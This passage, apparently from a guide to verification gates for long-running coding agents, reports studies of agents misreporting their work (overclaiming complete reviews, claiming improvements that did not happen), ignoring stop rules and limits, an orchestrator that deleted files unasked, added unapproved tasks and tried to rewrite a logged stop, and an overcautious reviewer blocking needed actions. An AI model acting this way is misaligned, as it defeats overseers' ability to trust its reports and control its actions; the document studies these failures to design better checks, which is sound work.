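Some technical details are still real requirements. If the owner's accountant uses a program that accepts only one file format, the tax report has to be in that format. Kiro offers a separate workflow that starts from the technical design, partly for products with strict speed or legal compliance requirements. In practice, it is hard to decide when to include technical details. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, was often unsure when to go beyond what the product should do and add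 them while trying out Spec Kit, and found the tool's documentation inconsistent on the point.

One test of whether a detail belongs in the specification is whether the owner would reject an otherwise good system that lacked it. The owner would reject a report that the accountant can't open, but wouldn't care about a missing index. Details that fail this test can go in the plan, where the agent can change them without breaking the specification.

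Criteria also don't all have to be written on the first day. The check for monthly totals can be written at the start because it depends only on the shop's records. The exact steps for testing the search page depend on which buttons and fields it will have, so they can be written just before work on that milestone begins.

### Who writes them

Only the owner knows that the old tax returns exist and that losing an order is worse than an ugly search page, but few shop owners would think to compare file digests. Anthropic's first long-running harness required a detailed specification from the user. Its developers later added a planning agent so that the user needed to write only one to four sentences.

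A planning agent can propose cases that the user has overlooked. In Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the agent drafts the criteria, including edge cases and error handling. The user can then ask it to look for gaps and contradictions before the design begins.

However, agents tend to write too many criteria. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug in 2025, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One of the stories asked for a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", which gives a checker nothing to test. Kiro now has a separate workflow for bugs, but users may still approve pages of plausible criteria without reading them.

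The executor is the most convenient author of acceptance criteria, since it has the details of what it will build and how to test it. But easy criteria also benefit the executor more than any other agent, and if it writes them after the code, they will probably describe whatever the code already does.

In Anthropic's March 2026 harness, the executor and the checker wrote the criteria for each stage of the build, or sprint, together in what Anthropic called a *sprint contract*. Before writing any code for a sprint, the executor proposed in a file what it would build and how to verify the result. The checker reviewed the proposal to make sure the executor would build the right thing, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The executor then built that stage, and the checker tested the running application against the contract.

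The product specification was deliberately general, so the contracts had to supply the details. In one run, the planning agent turned a one-sentence request for a retro video game maker into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all about the level editor. According to Anthropic, the checker's reports were specific enough for the executor to act on without further investigation. The checker still missed some bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

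A sprint contract prevents the executor from setting its own standard alone. But the executor and the checker were both Claude, and neither was the customer. In the shop, they might well agree to check the row count but not whether the months are right. The owner could guard against this by reading each contract before the work starts, looking only for missing criteria.

### Faults in the criteria themselves

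*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) is mainly about whether agents obey their own checks, but it also provides some figures on what goes wrong in written criteria. In its workflow for Claude Code, a reviewing agent compares each planning document with a fixed list of defects. The agent's 111 surviving reports cover 20 documents from four projects and contain 75 findings serious enough to block the work. Some findings cite several defects, so there are 90 defect citations in all.

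Eleven of these citations concern subjective acceptance criteria, second only to the 15 for unproven technical claims. Nine concern verifications that nobody could run as written, and another five concern plan steps with no verification.

Nobody established whether these findings were true defects. The reviewer reported defects in 106 of its 111 reports, although its instructions described a clean report as the normal outcome, so it may have reported defects too readily. All 11 citations of subjective criteria come from four specifications, which the agent reviewed repeatedly. Abdo and Brom's figures show what kinds of fault to look for, but not how common these are elsewhere.

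In the shop, "the search page is easy to use" would be a subjective criterion. "The monthly totals match the tax returns" looks much better, but the checker can't compare them if the returns exist only on paper in the owner's office. This fault is easy to miss when reading the criterion but obvious when somebody tries to run the check before the work starts. At that point, the check should run and fail because the database is still empty.

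*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tests an evaluation method on four kinds of worthless work: no changes, unrelated changes to the same program, a solution to a different task, and code with all the expected names but nothing inside. The first three earned no credit. The empty code never earned full credit, but a language model judge gave it partial credit three times. Solutions that developers had already accepted averaged 98.35, and experts confirmed that the missing points reflected real omissions.

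Good criteria must also accept work that is correct but unexpected. For some of its tasks, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) runs the checks on valid alternative solutions and on deliberately faulty ones. This can reveal checks that are so narrow they reject a valid solution or so loose they accept a faulty one.

The shop could do this on a small scale before the agent begins. Someone enters ten orders in a spreadsheet and builds the matching database by hand, then makes several damaged copies. One copy lacks an order, another has a July order in April, and a third has an altered spreadsheet. Each copy should fail the criterion written for its fault. A correct database with a different layout should pass. If it fails because the checking program looks for a table called "orders", the owner must either require that name in the specification or have someone change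 the check. These trials can only reveal weaknesses somebody thought to test for, but they are much less trouble than discovering at the import gate that the check never worked.

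## Checking a milestone and deciding what happens next

When the agent reports that the shop's import is finished, a checker has to apply the import's five criteria to the real database and spreadsheets. The result has to determine what the agent does next.

### The gate as an algorithm

Any gate can follow the same five steps:

1. Load the criteria from the file in which the owner fixed them before the work started.
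2. Gather evidence from the *environment*, meaning the files, databases and running programs that the work affects. For the import, the checker runs the import program on an empty database, adds up each month's orders and computes the digests of the spreadsheets.
3. Judge each criterion separately as met, unmet or unchecked, and save the evidence.
4. Combine these judgments into a verdict.
5. Act on the verdict. The run continues, the executor tries again, the harness restores an earlier state, or a person takes over.

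| Verdict | When it applies | What happens next | Example at the import gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Every criterion is met | The harness saves the state and the run continues | All orders and monthly totals match |
| Fail | A criterion is unmet and the executor can still repair the work | Retry, or undo and retry | Many of the 2019 orders are missing |
| Blocked | Nothing the agent is allowed to do would help | The run halts and a person decides | One spreadsheet is damaged and has no copy |
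| Ask | Only the user has the necessary information or authority | The run waits for an answer | Two different orders have the same number |

A criterion can't count as met until it has been checked. If the program that compares the totals with the tax returns crashes, there is no evidence about the months, and a pass would depend on the executor's claim that the criterion was met.

The owner may also want to end a run that isn't making progress. *Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends pausing after planning, after gathering information and after each major phase. At each pause, somebody compares progress with the specification and decides whether to continue, change or end the run.

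### Why the executor's report is not evidence

The easiest way to check a milestone is to read the executor's report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far such reports can be trusted. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked each agent to state the scope of its review. The files always fit in the model's context window. The researchers then compared each report with the agent's recorded tool calls.

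The coverage standard was lenient, counting a file as touched if a single line found only in that file had entered the agent's context. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of these misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

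The false claims often hid real faults. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew the review was unfinished.

The rates may be lower on ordinary work. The researchers designed large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined much of the design by testing the tasks on Claude Opus. But none of the prompts encouraged the agents to cheat, and an agent could have reported honestly by adding a sentence about the files it left out.

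A gate could therefore check the harness's log of tool calls. If the shop's executor reports that it verified every spreadsheet, the log shows whether it ever opened the 2019 file. The log can disprove a claim, but it can't prove that the work is right. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and agents still missed about a third of the defects.

The agents in this experiment were reviewing work, as a checker does, so a checker's claim to have examined every order deserves the same suspicion as the executor's. Adding more agents doesn't solve this. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, coverage improved, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

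### Manager, executor and auditor

*LongHorizon-Harness*, which a team at Alibaba released in August 2026, keeps the executor's claims out of the run's record of progress. It assigns language models to three roles, each with different access to the computer.

The *manager* keeps the task record and decides what to do next. It can't see the screen, open files or run commands, so it relies only on the original request, the record and the auditors' reports. It uses these to write a *contract* for one subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria, limits and references to relevant earlier evidence.

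The *executor* carries out the contract in a fresh context and is the only role allowed to change the task's files and programs. In the published experiments, it had up to 30 minutes per round. After each round, the harness discards the executor's working history and keeps only a short report.

The *auditor* also starts in a fresh context. It receives the contract and the executor's report, which may help it find the right files, but it must base its conclusions on what it finds in the environment. It has read-only access. The harness monitors the task's files during the audit, and if the auditor changes any of them, its report can no longer support an entry marked as completed.

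Each audit separately assesses whether the subtask is complete, incomplete or blocked, and whether the work is clean, suspect or in violation of a rule. For example, an import could contain every order and still violate the specification because the executor had edited a spreadsheet to make the numbers match.

The task record lists requirements, the files or other outputs produced so far, and facts about the environment. The manager marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. Let T be the original task, Sᵢ the record at the start of round i, and Vᵢ all the audit reports up to the end of that round. The update rule is:

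(Sᵢ₊₁, qᵢ₊₁, cᵢ₊₁) = Φ(T, Sᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here Sᵢ₊₁ is the new record, qᵢ₊₁ is the decision (execute, done, blocked or ask) and cᵢ₊₁ is the next contract, if there is more to do. Φ is the manager, a language model following instructions, so nobody can calculate the result by hand. Importantly, its inputs include the auditors' reports but not the executor's.

In the shop, the executor's "import complete" would reach the auditor but not the manager. The manager would read that orders from 2019 are missing, leave the import pending and write a contract for repairing it. The executor's report could still mislead the manager indirectly. If it listed every spreadsheet except the one for 2019, an auditor that followed the list might never open that file. The contract should therefore name the files to check.

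Read-only access also conflicts with some good criteria. The shop's first criterion requires the checker to run the import program, which fills a database. To run it, the checker would need a separate copy of everything.

### Compiling SQLite, and other audited work

A task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, shows how the loop handles a request with several easily missed conditions. The agent had to compile the database program SQLite with gcov, a tool that records which lines of a program have run, and make the result available in the command line. Claude Code, working alone with Qwen 3.7-Plus, completed part of the task but failed the final test.

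In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the manager turned the request into a contract covering where the source code came from, where the build was located, the gcov instrumentation, whether the program ran and could be found from the command line, and whether the supplied source archive was still intact. The auditor checked some of these conditions in each round before the manager moved on. By the end, the auditor had confirmed the program file, its place on the search path, its gcov symbols and the coverage files. An executor that stopped when the code compiled without errors would have had evidence for only some of these conditions.

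In another case, a document's headings had to use the proper heading style. Ordinary text in large bold type looks the same in a screenshot, so the auditor read the document's underlying code and confirmed the style of all 15 headings. During a data analysis task, the executor named a screenshot after one view, but it showed another. The file would have passed a check that it existed, but the auditor looked at the image and rejected it, and the manager ordered a new one.

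### Results and costs

All the runs in this table used Qwen 3.7-Plus:

| Benchmark | Baseline | With LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with baseline | Auditor's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (114 tasks mixing desktop and terminal) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times | 19.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal only) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer | 38.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (108 desktop tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) | 24.8% |

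The first two baselines are Claude Code with the same model, so they are fair comparisons for the loop as a whole. The OSWorld comparison is weaker because its baseline comes from the benchmark's official results, in which the agent could only operate the screen, one action at a time. The agent in LongHorizon-Harness could also use the terminal, which may explain some of the gain from three solved tasks to nine.

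The comparisons also add the manager, the fresh contexts and the auditor together. Nobody ran the loop without its auditor, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from checking and how much from better planning or shorter contexts.

The loop lowered scores on some tasks. On 34 OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the number solved from seven to twelve, but it failed three tasks that the baseline had solved and scored zero on two of them. On Terminal-Bench, success in system administration rose from 59.3% to 88.9%, while data science fell from 79.2% to 66.7% and mathematics from 91.7% to 75.0%. Data science has only eight tasks and mathematics four, each run three times, so chance may explain part of the decline. Alibaba's researchers suggest another reason, which is that the real standard in some tasks is hidden or ambiguous, and if the manager misreads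 it, the auditor will apply the same misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection, that LongHorizon-Harness is less suited to tasks where progress consists of uncertain inferences, because it depends on intermediate results that an auditor can verify independently. For example, an auditor can count the orders in a database but can't confirm halfway through a medical diagnosis that the leading hypothesis is right.

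The effect of auditing on token use depends heavily on the model. On the 17 game tasks in WeaveBench, the auditing loop raised Qwen's average use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task. It lowered Claude Opus 4.7's average from 16.5 million to 11.1 million, while the model's average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809, probably because a stronger model satisfies its contracts in fewer rounds. The most extreme case was a Minesweeper task, where Qwen's use rose from 6.0 million to 97.2 million tokens. Its score rose from 0.04 to 0.59, still below the 0.8 needed to pass.

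### Lenient checkers

A separate checker can find a fault and still pass the work. In early runs of its March 2026 harness, Anthropic saw the evaluating agent identify real problems, rationalize them as minor, and approve the work. The agent also tested the obvious paths but not the unusual ones.

Tuning the evaluator took several rounds, in which a developer read its logs, looked for judgments that a human would have made differently, and changed the prompt to correct them. Even so, Anthropic considers it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an executor critical of its own work. Once tuned, the evaluator caught faults such as a recording button that switched on without recording any sound.

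Checkers can also be too strict. Zhuang and colleagues had a small model review each of an agent's actions for safety and block any it considered unsafe. With this review, GPT-5.4's success rate on MettleBench fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, presumably because the reviewer blocked actions that the tasks needed. With GPT-5.4 mini, the review made little difference. Anyone making a checker more sceptical should therefore also test it on good work.

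One suspected cause of leniency is that a model reviewing its own work still has the whole conversation in its context, including its reasons for each decision. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with up to three runs of each.

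Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of reported errors that match planted ones) with *recall* (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer sees | F1 | Difference from the fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the work | 28.6% | |
| One review in the same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% | Not significant (p = 0.26) |
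| Subagent | The original request and the work | 23.8% | Not significant (p = 0.057) |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% | Significant (p = 0.004) |

The fresh session clearly beat only one of the three alternatives, a second look in the same session. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage over all three, but that came from the first run. Song later also excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records might not have been raw model output. With that run included, all three differences would be significant.

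The two groups of reviewers also wrote about the Korean work in different languages, the fresh reviewers in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean. The fresh reviewers may have benefited if the model works better in English, while the same-session reviewers may have benefited because the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions.

Even in the best condition, reviewers found only 27.1% of the planted errors. They worked from general headings such as "factual accuracy" and "completeness", without specific acceptance criteria. A checker at the shop's gate has the much narrower job of comparing July's total with a particular tax return, so the figure doesn't predict how well it would do. The result does suggest that opening a new session and asking for a review is a weak gate by itself.

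### How many faults get through

The effect of an imperfect checker is easy to calculate. Suppose that 30% of milestones break a stated criterion when they reach the gate, and that the checker catches 80% of these but wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. Of 1,000 milestones:

- 300 are faulty. The checker fails 240 and passes 60.
- 700 are good. The checker fails 70 and passes 630.

So 690 milestones pass, and 60 of them, or about 8.7%, are still faulty. In general, if b is the share of bad milestones, c the share of these that the checker catches, and w the share of good ones that it wrongly fails, the faulty share of the passed milestones is:

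b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − w)]

The rates are invented, but they give an idea of the harm a lenient checker can do. If the checker caught only half of the faulty milestones, about 19% of those that passed would be faulty. Strictness also causes unnecessary work. In the original example, 70 of the 310 failed milestones were good, so more than one in five repair orders would send the executor looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

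The errors also add up over a run. If each of the shop's four milestones has an 8.7% chance of being faulty after passing, independently of the others, the chance that all four are sound is 0.913^4, or about 69%. Roughly three in ten finished runs would therefore contain at least one fault that passed its check. This estimate counts only faults that break a written criterion.

A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers with the same rates erred independently and a milestone had to satisfy both, only about 2% of the passed milestones would be faulty, although the gate would wrongly fail 19% of the good ones. In practice, checkers share some mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to reviewers from other companies. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better or worse than a fresh session of Claude, but the two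 found partly different errors. Both found 41.2% of the errors that either one found.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. For the shop, a second model from another company is worth trying only if it is capable, and a program that compares order numbers is still better for anything it can check.

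### Retries, feedback and limits

After a failed check, the simplest response is to tell the executor what was wrong and let it try again. A message such as "orders dated after the twelfth of the month are missing for 2019" points the executor to the date format, while "the import failed its gate" doesn't tell it what to fix. But feedback can also reveal how to satisfy a check without fixing the fault. For example, an executor told only that July 2019 is €360 short could add €360 to one order.

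In MettleBench, Zhuang and colleagues told the agent only about the first unmet criterion, described in terms of what an observer would see, and never named the command or script behind the check. This makes it harder for the agent to work backwards from the test, but if its work has several faults, it has to discover them one at a time.

Retries need a limit because they cost money and give faulty work more chances to pass. If the executor keeps resubmitting the same faulty import to a checker that misses 20% of faults at random, the chance that it passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A program comparing order numbers gives the same verdict every time, so this risk arises only with checkers whose judgment varies, such as language models. These checkers should at least receive the reason the previous attempt failed and verify that particular repair.

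MettleBench ends a run when five submissions in a row fail at the same criterion. The released version of *LongHorizon-Harness* stops after 30 rounds by default and calls for human review if rounds repeatedly time out. AWS recommends setting time and token limits before the run and passing what remains to any agents the first one starts. Otherwise, an executor that has reached its limits could delegate the next attempt.

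A count of failures notices trouble late. In one WeaveBench task, Claude Code recognized that a dialog box wasn't responding but returned to it for more than 400 steps. No gate would have intervened, because the agent never submitted anything. Luo and colleagues look for this kind of stall while the work is going on. Their system keeps a list of what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to do, and computes a health score over the most recent steps:

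H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of items open at the start of that period that are still open, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the agent returns to the same situation. The system calculates this score for each kind of open item and uses the lower one. If three of four items remain open, eight of ten steps made no progress, and R is 0.5, then H = 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4.

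When the score falls to a set threshold, the system restricts the agent's next action. Depending on the problem, it blocks an action that changes nothing, breaks a repeating cycle, or directs the agent back to the open item if it has been working on something else. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the system had the best overall results on all four benchmarks with each of three models. It doesn't replace a gate, because an agent can make steady progress towards a wrong result.

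If retries run out, a person has to decide. That decision has to be added to the task record as a lasting requirement, or the next executor won't know about it. It also has to replace whatever it contradicts. Alibaba's researchers found that when new information from a user didn't override older evidence, the auditor could confirm an outdated state. If the shop owner explains that two orders with the same number are separate sales, somebody also has to change the criterion that every order number must occur exactly once.

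### Returning to an earlier state

Sometimes the executor can't repair the damage by carrying on. If it has overwritten a file, the original contents may be gone, and its context is full of plans based on the mistake. Starting over solves both problems but throws away all the good work.

AgentRewind, the recovery system that Zhuang and colleagues tested on MettleBench, lets the agent go back part of the way. It works in four steps:

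1. During the run, the system records every model output and tool call and saves a snapshot of the working directory at each one.
2. When a submission fails, the agent decides whether to repair the current work or go back. If it wants to go back, it can request a list of earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. The agent chooses a point and writes a note for its earlier self, covering what it tried and what to avoid.
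4. The system restores both the files and the agent's context to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

The work before the chosen point comes from the log, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it.

The researchers compared rewinding with carrying on from the failed state, and with restarting from the original files with a record of earlier failures. With GPT-5.4, the success rates were 62.2% for carrying on, 78.0% for restarting and 87.8% for rewinding. With GPT-5.4 mini, they were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%, but rewinding's advantage over restarting was not statistically significant for this model. The gains from rewinding were small on tasks that both models normally finished quickly and much larger on long ones.

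Restarting and rewinding led to different results in the astronomy task where GPT-5.4 mini overwrote six deliberately malformed files. Restarting recovered the files each time but erased the agent's repairs to the library, and after 26 restarts the agent still met only eight of the ten criteria. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but went back to just before it, kept the repaired library and met all ten criteria.

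A separate experiment started from 50 runs that had already failed the same criterion five times. Starting from identical copies of each failed state, agents that could only continue rescued 4 runs, while agents that could rewind rescued 15. Most runs failed even with rewinding, so it is no substitute for catching the error earlier.

Restoring only half of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the system reset the agent's context but left the files as they were, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for carrying on. In the shop, such an agent would not remember the import, so it would run it again and add every order to a database that already held most of them. The success rate was 65.9% when the system restored the files but not the context, and 51.2% when it left out the note.

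These results also depend on a good gate. MettleBench's checks were programs that returned the same result for the same files, so the agent always had a reliable signal that something was wrong. AgentRewind would help a shop little if its gate had passed the faulty import.

AgentRewind restores only files in the working directory. It can't withdraw a request sent over the network or reset a program running elsewhere. If the shop's database runs on a separate server, the wrongly dated orders will stay there unless the harness also restores a database backup. Once the shop has switched to the new system and sent customers confirmations from it, no rewind can recall those messages, so the strictest gate belongs immediately before the switch.

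## Whether agents obey their own gates

A failed check protects the shop only if the run then stops. In many workflows, the run stops only if the agent follows a written instruction to stop, and the same agent also runs the check and records the result. If the import gate fails because orders from 2019 are missing, the agent can write "known issue, continuing" in its log and start on the search page.

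### Persuasion, planning and controls in software

Frameworks for coding agents enforce their rules in three ways. Some rely on *persuasion*, meaning instructions in the prompt, which the model may ignore. Others rely on *front-loaded structure*, where people put their effort into a strong specification and plan, then trust the agent to build from them. Others use *controls the agent cannot edit*, such as a program that blocks the next milestone until a test has passed.

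In the shop, persuasion would be a prompt instruction not to start the search page until the import passes its gate. Front-loaded structure would give the agent a careful plan and the five import criteria, but nothing would make it apply them. With a control in software, the harness would compare the order numbers itself and start work on the search page only if they matched.

Consort, an open-source framework from the data company Databricks, relies on software controls. In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman describes two phases. Agents in roles such as product owner and test strategist first settle the specification, which Consort freezes. Other agents then build the software in short cycles, each starting with a test that the code doesn't yet pass. The agent that writes the code can't change a test to make it pass unless a later requirement has made the test obsolete.

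A test counts as passed only if it ran successfully on a *branch* of the real database, a quickly made private copy that agents can damage without affecting anyone else. An ordinary program coordinates the agents, so nobody can skip a step by arguing for it. The program also holds the work at each gate until a person approves it. The shop's checker could use a branch as the separate copy it needs to run the import program.

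Hartman supports the design with 25 years of software development experience and other engineers' reactions, but gives no measurements. The claim that such controls produce better software is still a hypothesis that no controlled experiment has tested.

### Instructions to stop

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files of 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents had made to those projects. Overall, agents followed the measurable instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never.

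*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on simple bugs from open-source projects that have rules for AI contributions. Some of these rules add a step, such as running certain tests. Others demand restraint, either by banning AI contributions or by reserving a step for a human. Stop rules seem to belong to this second group. Left to themselves, the agents never complied with a rule that demanded restraint.

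The researchers then sent each agent that had broken a rule one message naming the rule. Compliance with the testing rules rose to between 90% and 100%, depending on the agent. Agents sent the same kind of message about a banned contribution withdrew it in at most 23% of cases. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, kept its contribution all 30 times. Yang and colleagues suspect that training never rewards agents for stopping. They advise projects that are serious about such rules to enforce them outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the contribution.

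Agents may be more likely to obey a shop owner's stop rule, because the same person makes the request and sets the rule. In the experiment, the user asked for a fix that the project's rules forbade, so the agent had to either refuse the user or break the rules. The four models tested are also older than the best ones now available, although the stronger models in the experiment were no more likely to stop.

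The wording of a rule also affects how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put a certain comment in every new or changed function. Claude Opus 5 complied fully in 78.0% of sessions when the rule was a direct command, but in 64.2% when it began with "if". For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 71.6% and 35.6%. Stop rules usually begin with "if", as in "If the gate fails, halt." It might help to write "Halt after every milestone and wait for the verdict" instead, though the experiment tested only one trivial rule, with one sentence for each style.

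Long runs make all this harder because compliance tends to fall as an agent writes more code within a session, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). This is a risk for the shop, whose most important gate comes last, before the switch.

An agent that judges its own work can also obey the stop rule and never stop, because it always decides that the work has passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent claimed an improvement after each of 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. The gate relied on the agent's verdict and accepted every round, and the final work was 19% worse than its best earlier state. On a task where the judge could verify success from the product itself, the claims matched the results.

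### An audit of 247 checks

The workflow that Abdo and Brom built for Claude Code relies on persuading agents to follow almost all its rules. Their audit covers nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including a numerical solver in Fortran, several Python programs, revisions of technical books and the paper about the audit. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. In the projects with surviving transcripts, nearly all the work ran on Claude Opus 5.

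An agent called the *orchestrator* hands small blocks of tasks to an executor. Each task lists the files it may change. At the start of a round of work, the orchestrator records the size and modification time of every file in the project's main folder. After each block, it compares the folder with this record. If a file that no task listed has changed, the orchestrator must stop the round.

This check covers only the scope of the work, so a block with bad code can pass. It also doesn't identify who changed a file. In one project, the authors edited a book chapter online while an agent was working on a task whose declared scope included that chapter, and the check didn't detect the overlap.

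The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of the 247 checks, and only four of these stopped the work:

| Origin of the change | Flagged checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A file synchronisation program | 6 | The check stopped three rounds. Twice the orchestrator recorded the change as external, and once it deleted the files without asking. |
| The orchestrator, at the authors' request or with their permission | 3 | It continued twice with a note. Once it logged a stop and then tried to erase it. |
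| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | The orchestrator continued with a note. |
| The executor, which ran an extra syntax check | 1 | The check stopped the round. |

The executor caused only one of the 11 alarms and mostly kept to its declared files. It did break other rules, for example by deleting temporary folders without confirmation and rewriting code nobody had asked it to change. The larger problem was the orchestrator, which usually continued when it had to decide for itself whether a rule applied.

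The attempt to erase a stop began with a misunderstanding. The orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors gave a vague answer about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved these tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them to the executor within two minutes.

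When the authors saw the new figures, they ordered the old ones restored. No task covered the reversal, so the next check flagged it and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, the orchestrator ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued", but the script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log. The orchestrator continued anyway and checked the next block four minutes later, without hearing from the authors in between.

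The authors had ordered the reversal, so halting probably wouldn't have prevented any harm here. But an agent that can rewrite a verdict can also do so when there is a real problem, leaving the owner with no reliable record of what went wrong.

Abdo and Brom found more undeclared changes among the other 236 checks, in some that the orchestrator had passed. At least three times, the orchestrator had also taken a new inventory that included changes made outside any task, so later checks could not detect them.

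Some of the orchestrator's departures from the rules did not save time. The instructions called for one review of each document, but in the three projects with transcripts the orchestrator ordered 51 additional reviews, which used about three quarters of the reviewer's tokens. It also added its own text to 39 of the 81 recorded requests, such as claims that earlier faults had been fixed, although the reviewer was supposed to judge the document independently.

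The audit can't show whether the gates prevented anything, because no comparable work ran without them. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and are the subjects of the study. Claude Code classified the flagged changes from logs it had written, and no second person repeated the classification. The orchestrator also saved too few inventories for anyone to recompute the individual checks. The attempted rewrite is better documented than most of the other cases because its transcript and version history survive, but a single case can only prove that such attempts are possible, not how common they are.

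### A limit of 30 and a loop of 67

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing persuasion with software controls. In this work, agents translated parts of MCFM, a program that simulates particle collisions, from Fortran to C++. One check deliberately altered each translated file to confirm that a benchmark result changed, which guards against tests that pass only because they never use the file. Another confirmed that the unaltered file reproduced the original program's result within a fixed tolerance.

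In two of the setups, an author agent did the work and a reviewer agent checked it, for up to five cycles. The setups differed in how they enforced limits. CodeScribe, the researchers' own harness, checked every tool call before running it, blocked any that broke a rule, and counted iterations (each is one call to the model and the actions that follow). The Claude Code version stated the same kinds of limits in its prompts and gave the agents an unrestricted shell.

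In the prompted Claude Code loop, the author agent often exceeded its limit of 30 iterations, once reaching 67. None of the eight CodeScribe runs exceeded its limit, because the program enforced it. With Claude Opus 5, CodeScribe cost $0.95 to $1.07 per translated file, while two runs of the Claude Code loop cost $1.18 and $1.88.

The costs are weak evidence about enforcement. The two loops used different harnesses, which also managed tools and stored context differently. The prompted loop ran only three times, and the cheaper of its two Opus 5 runs benefited from notes that Claude Code had saved in an earlier run. The overrun is easier to interpret because the agent had a written limit and exceeded it, regardless of any differences in cost or memory.

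Under enforcement, each refused tool call also used up an iteration, and Claude Sonnet 5 used much of its budget on retries. In CodeScribe, it made at least 130 tool calls per finished file, compared with about 40 in its single run of the prompted loop. Both approaches finished three files per run.

The enforced limits also did not help with a gap in the specification. One Fortran file defined four number formats, and nobody had specified how to translate them. Four CodeScribe runs replaced the formats with plain integers and passed every test, because none of the translated code used the definitions. Only one agent flagged the file for a person, in an early Claude Code run where the limits were stated in prompts.

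Under the researchers' approval gate, agents translate files in groups of about five. A script blocks new groups while three finished groups are waiting for human approval, or while a waiting group contains a failed file. The agents can read the approvals file, but only people may write to it. This lets the agents work a little ahead of the reviewers without letting them approve their own work.

### False alarms and rigid stops

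A bad check does more harm when the agent can't overrule the stop, and people who see enough false alarms will weaken the gate themselves. Three of the four stops in Abdo and Brom's audit came from the synchronisation program. In the project where it caused two of those stops, Abdo and Brom told the orchestrator to resume without asking at each step.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for database operations in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. Just before an agent's action took effect, another program made a change that either was harmless, such as adding an audit note, or made the action unsafe. A guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked the action in all the harmless cases, and one that reacted to a new version of the affected record blocked it in 80% of them. A guard that tested the stated safety conditions blocked the action in none of the harmless cases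 and blocked every unsafe action those conditions covered. It let through all five additional hazards that the conditions did not cover.

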